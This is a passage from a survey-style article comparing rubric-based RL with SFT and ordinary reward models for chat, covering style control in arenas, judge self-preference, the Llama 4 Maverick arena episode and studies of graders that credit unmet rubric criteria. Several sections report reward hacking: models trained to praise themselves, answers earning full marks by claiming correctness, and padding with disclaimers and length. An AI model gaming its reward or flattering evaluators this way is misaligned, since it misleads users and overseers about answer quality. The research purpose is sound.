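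| Llama 8B, SFT then RLSR | 10.6 | 1,077 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 8.3 | 1,508 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B, RLSR | 14.2 | 940 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT then RLSR | 17.5 | 1,064 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 32B, SFT | 14.1 | 1,350 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 32B, RLSR | 20.1 | 968 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 32B, SFT then RLSR | 20.5 | 1,055 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

Adding RLSR after SFT raised every model's AlpacaEval score by 5.3 to 15.6 points, with both datasets and both embedding models. RL without a rubric can therefore improve substantially on SFT on this test, even with no new prompts or reference answers. But no model received more SFT in place of RLSR, so some of the gain may come from extra training.

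RLSR alone beat SFT alone in 9 of the 12 AlpacaEval comparisons, which is less consistent than the paper's summary implies. The other three all used INFINITY data. SFT did better on the Llama model with both embedding models, and slightly better on the 32-billion-parameter model with the smaller embedding model.

RLSR also scored higher than SFT in every Arena-Hard comparison, but the scores are too close to zero to estimate the size of the gain with much precision. No score exceeded 6.9. On 500 prompts, a score of 3 has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is as large as many of the differences.

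RLSR's answers on TULU were shorter than those from SFT, so longer answers don't explain its lead. The length adjustment favours RLSR here. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the raw AlpacaEval score was slightly lower with RLSR (10.4) than with SFT (10.9), but the length-controlled score was 6 points higher.

The choice of SFT data mattered more than RL. For all three models, SFT alone on INFINITY scored higher on AlpacaEval than SFT followed by RLSR on TULU. A weak SFT dataset can make RL look more necessary than it is.

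RLSR after SFT also improved instruction following. With TULU data, it raised the 32-billion-parameter model's IFEval score by 13.3 points, from 68.2 to 81.5. RubricHub's rubric RL raised its SFT model's IFEval score by 12.6 points, though from a higher starting point. SFT was still essential for the Llama model, which scored 58.4 on IFEval after SFT on TULU and 13.7 after RLSR alone.

*RLSR* shows that a gain over SFT is not, by itself, evidence that the rubric caused it. The paper doesn't compare against a rubric reward, so it can't show that similarity is as good a reward as a rubric.

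### Reward models that write their own rubrics

Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW are trained on pairs of answers with known preferences, as ordinary reward models usually are. Each consists of two copies of Qwen3-8B, one that writes a rubric for a prompt and one that judges answers with it.

To train Rubric-RM, Liu and colleagues showed a language model a better and a worse answer to each prompt and asked it to write criteria that explained the difference. The criteria include hard rules, such as a paragraph limit, and broader principles, such as original expression. The researchers discarded any rubric that the model couldn't use to identify the better answer. They then trained the rubric writer and the judge by supervised fine-tuning.

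Xu and colleagues added RL in alternating stages. They trained the judge while keeping the rubric writer fixed, then trained the rubric writer while keeping the judge fixed. Both received a reward when the judge picked the answer that the data marked as better.

Rubric-ARROW scores one response at a time instead of comparing two. For each criterion, Jiang and colleagues use the judge's probability of answering "true" minus its probability of answering "false", instead of a 1 or 0. If the judge's probability of "true" is 0.95 for one response and 0.60 for another, and the rest goes to "false", the responses score 0.90 and 0.20. With ordinary verdicts, both would score 1. The finer scores produce fewer ties, which helps GRPO.

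All three projects used their reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. The table compares one round of this training with earlier results for SFT, RLCF and two ordinary reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

| Training | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.3 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 32.6 | 29.2 | 33.3 |
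| DPO, ArmoRM | 50.8 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| DPO, Skywork | 55.1 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| DPO, RLCF's checklists | 54.6 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| DPO, Rubric-RM | 52.9 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| DPO, Rubric-ARM | 57.8 | 59.5 | 42.5 |
| DPO, Rubric-ARROW | 53.5 | 54.3 | 45.7 |

Skywork scores 41.5 on AlpacaEval, about the same as Rubric-RM's 41.3, and beats both Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARROW on raw Arena-Hard scores. Only Rubric-ARM beats Skywork on all three measures. ArmoRM does much worse than Skywork, so choosing between two ordinary reward models can matter as much as choosing between an ordinary one and a rubric.

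The style-controlled scores favour the rubric rewards more strongly, but the style adjustment was probably calculated in two different ways. In the first five rows, which come from the RLCF paper, style control lowers every score by 3.4 to 8.5 points, whereas it raises every score by 0.1 to 3.5 points in the results that the three projects measured themselves.

Rubric-ARM's gain of 16.7 points is measured from the starting model's style-controlled score of 42.8, which is one of the copied scores. When Yang and colleagues tested the same starting model, they got almost the same raw score, 51.9, but a style-controlled score of 53.4. If 53.4 is the right starting point, Rubric-ARM gained only about 6 points.

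Copying results can cause errors on other tests too. Liu and colleagues ran RLCF's released model on InFoBench and got 81.5, compared with the published 84.1, so small leads over the copied results are unreliable.

On WildBench, another chat benchmark that uses real user requests, one round of DPO with each of the three rubric rewards raised the starting model's score from 48.7 to about 53.6. The published comparison doesn't include Skywork or ArmoRM, so it doesn't show whether either would match that gain.

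### How much better rubrics add

Yang and colleagues kept the training method and the grader fixed and changed only how a language model writes the rubrics. Their method, Rubrics on Trial, proposes one criterion at a time and tests each criterion on two pairs of answers:

1. A model writes an answer that meets the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails the criterion.
2. The model writes the best answer it can that fails the new criterion, then edits it so that it meets the criterion.
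3. A judge compares the answers in each pair. The criterion stays only if the judge prefers the answer that meets it both times.

The second pair removes criteria that sound sensible but aren't needed. For example, a proposed criterion might require at least two separate steps of reasoning when a prompt asks which of three numbers is prime. This criterion fails the test because adding a second step to a good one-step explanation doesn't improve it, even though deleting the steps from an answer makes it worse. Several of the formatting requirements in RubricHub's card-game example might fail too.

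Harmful rubric criteria are easier to spot by comparing answers written to satisfy the rubrics than by reading the rubrics alone. Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which version was better. On RubricBench, it chose correctly 72% of the time from the rubrics alone and 84% of the time from the answers. On the medical prompts in HealthBench, its accuracy rose from 40% to 91%.

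They then used GRPO to train three models on WildChat prompts. ChaseTail is an earlier method that also improves rubrics over several rounds.

| Model and test | Before training | Rubrics written in one pass | ChaseTail | Rubrics on Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 16.7 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 29.1 | 31.9 | 35.7 | 38.5 |
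| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 40.2 | 42.2 | 43.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Arena-Hard, raw | 25.9 | 28.9 | 31.7 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard, raw | 51.9 | 54.1 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard, raw | 73.0 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 76.1 |

Better rubrics helped Qwen2.5-7B the most of the three models. Rubrics generated in a single pass raised its AlpacaEval score by 2.8 points, while Rubrics on Trial raised it by 9.5. For Qwen3-4B, Rubrics on Trial led ChaseTail by only 0.2 points on AlpacaEval, which is too small to count as a difference.

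This experiment shows that the content of a rubric affects the chat score. Every trained model used rubrics, so it can't show whether they work better than an ordinary reward or SFT. The training grader, GPT-4.1-mini, and the benchmark judge, GPT-4.1, are from the same family and may share biases that inflate all the gains.

### The same RL with an ordinary reward model

Jiang and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for chat, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO once with each of several reward models. The table adds Xu and colleagues' GRPO result for Rubric-ARM. RM-R1 is a reward model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and RIFL is based on He and colleagues' method.

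| Reward for GRPO | IFEval, whole prompts, strict | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, ordinary reward model | 72.3 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| RM-R1, reasoning reward model | 73.6 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| RIFL, rubric | 73.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
| Rubric-ARROW with SFT only | 74.5 | 51.4 | 44.9 |
| Rubric-ARM | 76.2 | 56.2 | 44.8 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 76.2 | 50.9 | 49.3 |

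Skywork raised the length-controlled score by 9.4 points, and the four rubric rewards raised it by 9.2 points on average. Three of the four did slightly worse than Skywork, so using a rubric gave no general advantage on this test.

The full version of Rubric-ARROW did better, gaining 13.1 points. Skywork therefore achieved about 70% of the best rubric reward's gain, a difference of 3.7 points. That difference is uncertain because, with 805 prompts, its standard error is about 2.5 points if the two results are independent, and each reward seems to have had only one training run. On the raw score, Rubric-ARROW led Skywork by 0.4 points.

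Rubric-ARROW's lead probably doesn't come from the rubric format. The SFT-only version also scored answers against rubrics but finished 0.7 points behind Skywork. The lead appeared after RL trained the rubric writer and the judge to agree with known preferences. An ordinary reward model might also improve with more training on suitable data.

Switching from DPO to GRPO raised the length-controlled score by a further 4.1 points with Skywork, 3.6 with Rubric-ARROW and 2.3 with Rubric-ARM. The Skywork gain is less certain because its DPO result came from another team, but the benefit of training on fresh answers, as GRPO does, clearly isn't limited to rubric rewards.

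*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trained models to reason in writing before answering and scored the answers with an ordinary reward model. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained this way without SFT, beat Meta's instruct model by 5.5 points on chat benchmarks. Written reasoning added an average of 1.5 to 4 points across all the benchmarks, compared with similar training without it.

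Rubrics have a clearer advantage in instruction following. Training with Skywork as the reward left the strict IFEval score almost unchanged, while Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW each raised it by 3.7 points, or 20 prompts. These gains are larger than those from RLCF, RIFL or *Autorubric*, but checks by programs may have contributed to them. Both reward models trained on OpenRubrics data, where the preferred answer in some pairs was chosen because it passed every such check.

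The two kinds of reward have different strengths, so developers can combine them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds an independent score for overall quality to scores from a rubric and from code checks.

RubricHub reports a 39.5-point gain on Arena-Hard V2, but nobody has published a matching run with an ordinary reward. That run would start from the same SFT model and use the same chat prompts, but gpt-oss-120B would give each answer a single overall rating instead of checking criteria. In the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a grader with no rubric produced most of the gain over SFT. If chat behaves similarly, most of RubricHub's gain would come from RL with a strong grader, and the rest from the rubrics.

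## How much of a chat score can style account for?

Correcting for answer length removes about half of the AlpacaEval gains from four rubric rewards, and a similar share of the gain from an ordinary reward model. RubricHub's gain on Arena-Hard V2 is much larger, but outsiders can't make the same correction because Li and colleagues published one score per model and no answer lengths.

Style covers an answer's length, headings, bold text, lists and tone. People and judge models both rate some styles higher than others, so a model's chat score can rise when its style changes, even if its content doesn't improve.

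### How people vote on length

The data company Scale AI runs a chat arena in which registered users compare two anonymous answers during their own conversations. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If an answer's side of the screen made no difference, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner.

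That is more lopsided than the 74.4% that RubricHub's best chat model scored on Arena-Hard V2. But people may not like length for its own sake. Better models may also write more, and a longer answer may include something useful that the shorter one left out.

The same users also preferred richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thinking.

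### Separating style from skill

Style control tries to estimate how two models would compare if their answers looked alike. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a skill s and predicts the result of a comparison from the difference:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%. The number inside the brackets is the log-odds of winning, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Style control adds a second term:

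P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + γz)

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and γ is a coefficient for how much that difference matters. With several style features, each has its own z and γ, and the terms are summed.

A regression then finds the skills and coefficients that best fit the winners of many thousands of comparisons. It can separate skill from style because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. If A beats B more often on the prompts where A's answer is longer, the regression raises γ. Any advantage A keeps when the two answers are equally long counts toward its skill. Setting z to 0 gives the adjusted win rate.

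LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method on Chatbot Arena with four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02, but 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. It then normalises the results, which usually means expressing them in standard deviations. If so here, the third column below shows how often an answer would win an otherwise even match with a lead of one standard deviation on that feature alone.

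| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Win rate in an even match | Coefficient without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 |

Length mattered far more than formatting. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long. A coefficient therefore depends on which other features the regression includes, and it may reflect the effect of something nobody measured.

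These votes are from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models, so the exact effect sizes are out of date. Style control moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS's overall table shows Llama 3.1 405B in 6th place before and after style control, and the model gained only one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS said it rose substantially.

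A year later, Scale AI ran a similar regression on its own votes and added loading time as a feature. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, dropped from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat took the lead.

### What style could do to a score of 74.4

The following example is invented. A win rate of 74.4% over a baseline corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.744 / 0.256) = 1.07. If style accounted for 0.8 of that 1.07, the remaining 0.27 would correspond to a win rate of about 57%, so most of the lead over the baseline would come from style.

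A contribution of 0.8 would be very large by the standards of the 2024 votes, because a model would need to lead its rival by about 2.5 standard deviations on all four features. A lead of two standard deviations on each would contribute 0.65 and leave an adjusted win rate of about 60%.

Style could explain part of RubricHub's gain from RL after SFT. The SFT model won 34.9% of its comparisons, or −0.62 in log-odds, and RL raised the log-odds by 1.69. If the SFT answers had no style advantage and the RL answers had the 0.65 from the last example, style would explain 38% of the gain. With an advantage of 0.8, it would explain 47%. Style could explain the whole gain only if it affected the Arena-Hard judge's choices much more than it affected the votes people cast in 2024, which is possible.

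RubricHub's score may also be style-controlled already, since it matches one of Hou and colleagues' scores. If so, the adjustment has removed the effects of length and formatting, and any remaining inflation would have to come from traits it doesn't measure.

### What remains after correcting for length

AlpacaEval's length correction uses the same idea with length as the only feature of style. It estimates how the judge's preference changes with the difference in length, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. According to LMSYS, it measures the difference as:

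z = tanh((length of A − length of B) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the length differences. An answer that is one standard deviation longer than the other gets a z of 0.76, two gives 0.96, and four gives almost exactly 1. Because tanh flattens out for large values, making a much longer answer even longer hardly changes the correction.

Some of the chat experiments described earlier report AlpacaEval scores both with and without length control. The table shows how much GRPO raised each score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. Before GRPO, the model scored 33.5 without length control and 36.2 with it.

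| Reward | Raw gain | Length-controlled gain | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, ordinary reward model | 17.0 | 9.4 | 45% |
| RM-R1, reasoning reward model | 19.7 | 6.5 | 67% |
| RIFL, rubric | 14.3 | 6.2 | 57% |
| Rubric-ARROW with SFT only | 17.9 | 8.7 | 51% |
| Rubric-ARM | 22.7 | 8.6 | 62% |
| Rubric-ARROW | 17.4 | 13.1 | 25% |

The four rubric rewards raised the raw score by an average of 18.1 points and the length-controlled score by 9.2. Length therefore seems to account for about as much of the gain with rubrics as with other rewards. The exact shares are uncertain because the starting model's length-controlled score is the same as in the earlier RLCF paper, so the two projects may have copied it instead of measuring it again.

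The comparison between finished models doesn't depend on the starting score. Rubric-ARM beats Skywork by 5.7 points on the raw score but loses by 0.8 after the correction, whereas Rubric-ARROW's small raw lead over Skywork grows. A reader with only the raw scores would misjudge which of the two rubric rewards produces better answers at a given length.

The correction can also raise a score, as it did for the short answers of the largest model in *RLSR*.

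The Arena-Hard results are different, with larger gains after style control. In the RLCF experiment, which used the first version of the test, training on checklists raised the raw score by 3.3 points and the style-controlled score by 5.6. Training with Skywork raised them by 3.8 and 7.5. Both kinds of training therefore made the model's score depend less on its style. Both used DPO, whereas the models in the AlpacaEval table were trained with on-policy RL, which has more opportunity to push a model towards long answers.

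Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. *Autorubric* is another exception, since its answers had become about a third shorter by the time its test score peaked. Publishing the raw score, style-controlled score and mean answer length for RubricHub's SFT and RL models would take little work and would settle much of the question.

### What judge models prefer

All the coefficients so far come from human votes, but most papers on rubric RL use judge models. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2024 paper published at ICLR 2025, found no correlation between judge models' preferences and results on a large collection of more concrete tests. This suggests that a method can score higher with a judge model without improving on anything else, although the judge models in that study are now old.

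In a more recent paper, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewarded bad habits on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B with rubric RL on instruction-following prompts. One run used the rubric reward alone. In each of the others, a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 when it found one particular trait, such as explicit self-praise. The instruction-following column appears to show strict IFBench scores.

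| Training | Instruction following | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Rubric reward only | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for a certain format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The model that learned to praise itself scored 9.6 points lower on instruction following than the model trained on the rubric alone, but 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that some of these habits happen to suit the judge that compares the answers.

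A 2-point difference could be due to chance, since its standard error is between 1.5 and 2 points for a test of this size. In a second set of runs, on medical prompts, the bonus for self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score from 10.6 to 8.5. The experiment shows that a model can become much worse at following instructions while its Arena-Hard score stays about the same, but it doesn't establish that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores for self-praise.

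This is also the closest these experiments come to measuring the effect of a confident tone. Style control wouldn't correct for that effect, because none of its four features measures whether an answer contains claims about its own quality.

### Judges that favour their own family

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour answers that resemble its own. It matters here because the same family of models may write the SFT answers, write the rubrics and judge the results. For RubricHub, GPT-5.1 wrote the SFT answers and helped to write the rubrics. If another GPT model judged the chat test, self-preference could have raised the scores of both the SFT model and the RL model.

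The SFT and RL models probably wouldn't benefit equally from a GPT judge's stylistic preferences. SFT trains a model to reproduce GPT-5.1's answers word for word, including its usual phrases, openings and closings. RL rewards a model only for meeting the criteria that GPT-5.1 wrote. A GPT judge might therefore favour the SFT model, and the scores would then understate the gain from RL. But criteria that ask for thorough coverage and bold headings might raise the judge's scores even more than copying GPT-5.1's style does. The size of either effect in RubricHub is unknown.

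Using a judge from a different model family than the one that wrote the SFT answers gives some protection against self-preference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, GPT-5.1 again wrote the SFT answers, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge. SFT beat rubric RL on chat, which can't be explained by a GPT judge scoring its own style higher.

Judges unrelated to the model can also disagree widely. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, which trained a Qwen model with a Qwen grader, the fixed-rubric model's win rate was 9.4 points higher with GPT-5.2 as the judge than with Claude Opus 4.5. An average rubric reward raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by about as much.

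Human voters have shown something similar to self-preference. Arena, formerly LMArena, began counting votes from ongoing conversations in May 2026. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that a model had an advantage in these votes if it came from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies. Voters also favoured the answer on the left. Arena added a term for each bias to its regression, as it had for style.

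A benchmark could estimate self-preference by adding the same kind of term to the regression, set to 1 when the judge and the model that wrote the answer come from the same family and 0 otherwise. This would require judges from several families. With only one judge, the term would have the same value for every answer from a given model, so the regression couldn't separate the judge's self-preference from the model's skill.

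### What the adjustment misses, and what it takes away

Style control adjusts for only four features, so votes won by any other trait, such as flattery, false confidence or invented personal anecdotes, still count as skill. For example, two answers with 200 words each and no formatting have a style difference of 0 on all four features, even if one begins by telling the user that the question shows rare insight.

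LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later expanded the list of style features to include the number of emojis and a five-point sentiment scale from very negative to very positive. Controlling for sentiment would discount some flattery but also some deserved warmth, and Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may accompany better answers.

The style adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. On a mathematics problem, an answer that works through each step is longer than a bare result and more likely to be correct. Even if such answers win because they are correct, the regression attributes part of their advantage to length and subtracts it from the score. LMSYS uses almost the same example to explain why its analysis can't prove that style caused the votes.

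Controlling for loading time, as Scale AI did, raises the same difficulty. That control alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. When longer reasoning improved an answer, the adjustment also removed part of that improvement. Scale AI found that reasoning helped on harder prompts but made little difference on easier ones, which were more common.

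The regression also simplifies by giving each feature a single coefficient, which averages its effect across all kinds of prompts. Numbered steps help in a recipe but are out of place in a love poem. For a benchmark such as Arena-Hard V2, which combines software problems with creative writing, separate coefficients for the two parts would make more sense.

An experiment could avoid several of these problems by rewriting an SFT model's answers in the RL model's style, with the same claims but more headings, lists and words, and having the judge compare the two versions. Any preference for the rewritten answers would be due to presentation. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

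Even a perfect adjustment for style wouldn't settle whether style should count. There is a good case that it should. Ordered steps and headings make an answer easier to follow on a screen. Scale AI's users ranked OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini lower partly because those models often returned unformatted text, which a reader could reasonably call a defect. Style is also much of the reason people read stories.

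One argument against counting style is that few people check the facts in two long answers before choosing one, so a polished answer can win despite false claims. People also vote soon after reading, so a vote may not reflect the extra time that longer answers take someone who reads fifty of them a week.

The style-adjusted score is the better guide for comparing SFT and RL, even for someone who thinks style matters, because headings, lists and fuller answers are easy to teach. SFT on a few thousand well-formatted examples can do it, and often a line in the system prompt is enough. If RL's lead over SFT disappeared after the adjustment, RL would have improved something a developer could have improved much more easily. A lead that remained would be harder to get in other ways. Fiction is the exception, because the style that matters there is in the sentences, which none of the arena's features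 describes.

### A model tuned for the arena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, the model that He and colleagues later used for RIFL, and publicised a high rating on LMArena. The rating belonged to a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had tuned to appeal to voters. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

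In the fine print, Meta described that version as an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised to test the version the public could download.

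That version did much worse. It ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. In September 2025 it also finished near the bottom of Scale AI's arena, just above o4-mini among 13 models, though most of its rivals were newer by then.

In a reply quoted by AiNews, Meta called the experimental model "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

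The two versions ranked about thirty places apart despite sharing a name and a release date. Users noticed that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the experimental one, so some of the difference is probably style. Nobody outside Meta can say how much, because the company didn't publish how it trained the experimental version. None of the statements mentions rubrics, so the episode is evidence about tuning a model to an arena's voters, whatever the method, and not about rubric RL.

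LMArena promised to tighten its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, which restricts the leaderboard to models that the public can use. A developer that wants a rating for a model just before its release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the rating until it has tested that model.

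Developers may still test several unreleased variants under anonymous names and see the results privately, as far as Arena's capacity allows. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* defended this practice by saying that every developer has the same right to it. A developer who tests ten variants and releases the highest-rated one will tend to pick one whose rating was partly due to luck. To address this, Arena marks the rating as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes.

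Fresh votes correct for luck but not for voters' taste in style. If the winning variant won because its answers were the longest or most flattering, new voters will probably like it for the same reasons. The policy prevents a repeat of Meta's substitution, but a developer can still tune a model to please voters, as long as it releases the model they voted for.

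## When the rubric score rises, do the answers get better?

Answers to medical and science prompts improve only partly. Rubric RL made medical answers more complete but also much longer, and three frontier models that judged them without the rubric usually preferred the answers from before RL. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from these two subjects, so applying it to chat and writing is partly extrapolation.

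Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published the fullest test in May 2026. They checked whether graders credited criteria that answers didn't meet, and whether answers that did meet the criteria could still be worse because the rubric left out something that matters.

### Four runs and a panel

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, 19,806 science prompts from RubricHub. Each subject had two runs that differed only in the grader, which was either weak (GPT-4o-mini) or strong (gpt-oss-120B).

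A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, then graded the answers with the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it mostly erred by giving answers credit they hadn't earned.

### Credit that the panel rejects

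Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked 300 test prompts in each subject. They picked out the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated how much of this new credit was wrong:

rejected share = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

In the lighthouse example, suppose the grader credits only the narrator criterion at one check and all three criteria at the next. The newly credited criteria are the open ending (weight 3) and the length (weight 2). If the whole panel finds that the story names the sender, and so rejects the credit for the open ending, the rejected share is 3/5, or 60%.

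| Prompts | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | rises from 39% to 65% | stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rises from 63% to 75% | stays between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-grader runs, the panel rejected between two thirds and three quarters of what the model had apparently just learned. In medical runs with the weak grader, the rejected share for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

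Language models described the experiment's 53,447 cases of rejected credit and sorted them by type. In 36%, the criterion required several things and the answer contained only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't state or didn't support. In the other 29%, the grader accepted a related point instead of the exact one required. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The science answers described earlier, which earned full marks by stating that they were correct, are an extreme case of the same grading weakness.

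The rejected share overstates the damage because it covers only new credit. Once a model has learned most of what it can, much of the new credit probably comes from criteria that its answers meet at one check and miss at the next. The panel's total score, which shows the net effect, stopped rising with the weak grader but stayed above its starting level. In the medical run, it rose from 24.6% to about 38% by step 250 and was 36.0% at step 450. In science, it rose from 30.2% to 35.7% and then slipped to 35.3%.

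The result was similar on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers using rubrics written by physicians. With the weak grader, the score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper's text gives a quarter). With the strong grader, the score reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using an F1 score that averages performance on met and unmet criteria. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong grader scored just over 80 in both subjects. Since the strong grader agrees with experts about as well as the panel's members do, it may sometimes be right when the panel overrules it. The evidence against the weak grader is firmer, because it scored only 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

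### A stopping signal without a judge

In the weak-grader runs, the rubric reward kept rising almost to the end and gave no sign that training should stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judge. The model writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view. The check then measures how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric:

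gap = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric)] / answer length

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards 0 as the answers the model writes from the prompt alone become more like those it would write if it could also see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could use the gap to detect when a weak grader has stopped being useful. It probably wouldn't help them find criteria missing from the rubric, because the answers it uses as a target follow the same rubric.

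### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubrics by comparing the starting model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong grader. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged the same pairs without it.

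In the rubric-free comparison, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics are the cause. A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for these prompts by what each one checks. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require an answer to be correct, or to leave something out, carried 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it might mislead.

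Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can meet those criteria by adding the same advice to see a doctor to almost every answer.

The average answer also became 2.8 times as long, growing from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. With the weak grader, medical answers became 4.1 times as long. Science answers became 1.6 times as long with the strong grader and 2.4 times as long with the weak one.

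Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual prompts through eight points in the strong-grader medical run. As answers got longer, they tended to meet more inclusion criteria (r = 0.53), but length was unrelated to the other kind of criterion. Answers that met more inclusion criteria also tended to make more factual claims (r = 0.44) and more false ones (r = 0.20). Rubric RL doesn't have to lengthen answers, since *Autorubric*'s were shorter, but the rubrics in this medical run tended to reward longer ones.

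### Are the longer answers worse?

The 78.4% figure depends heavily on the judges' instructions, which were to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it puts the longer answer at a disadvantage. Judges told only to pick the better answer might have favoured the starting model less often.

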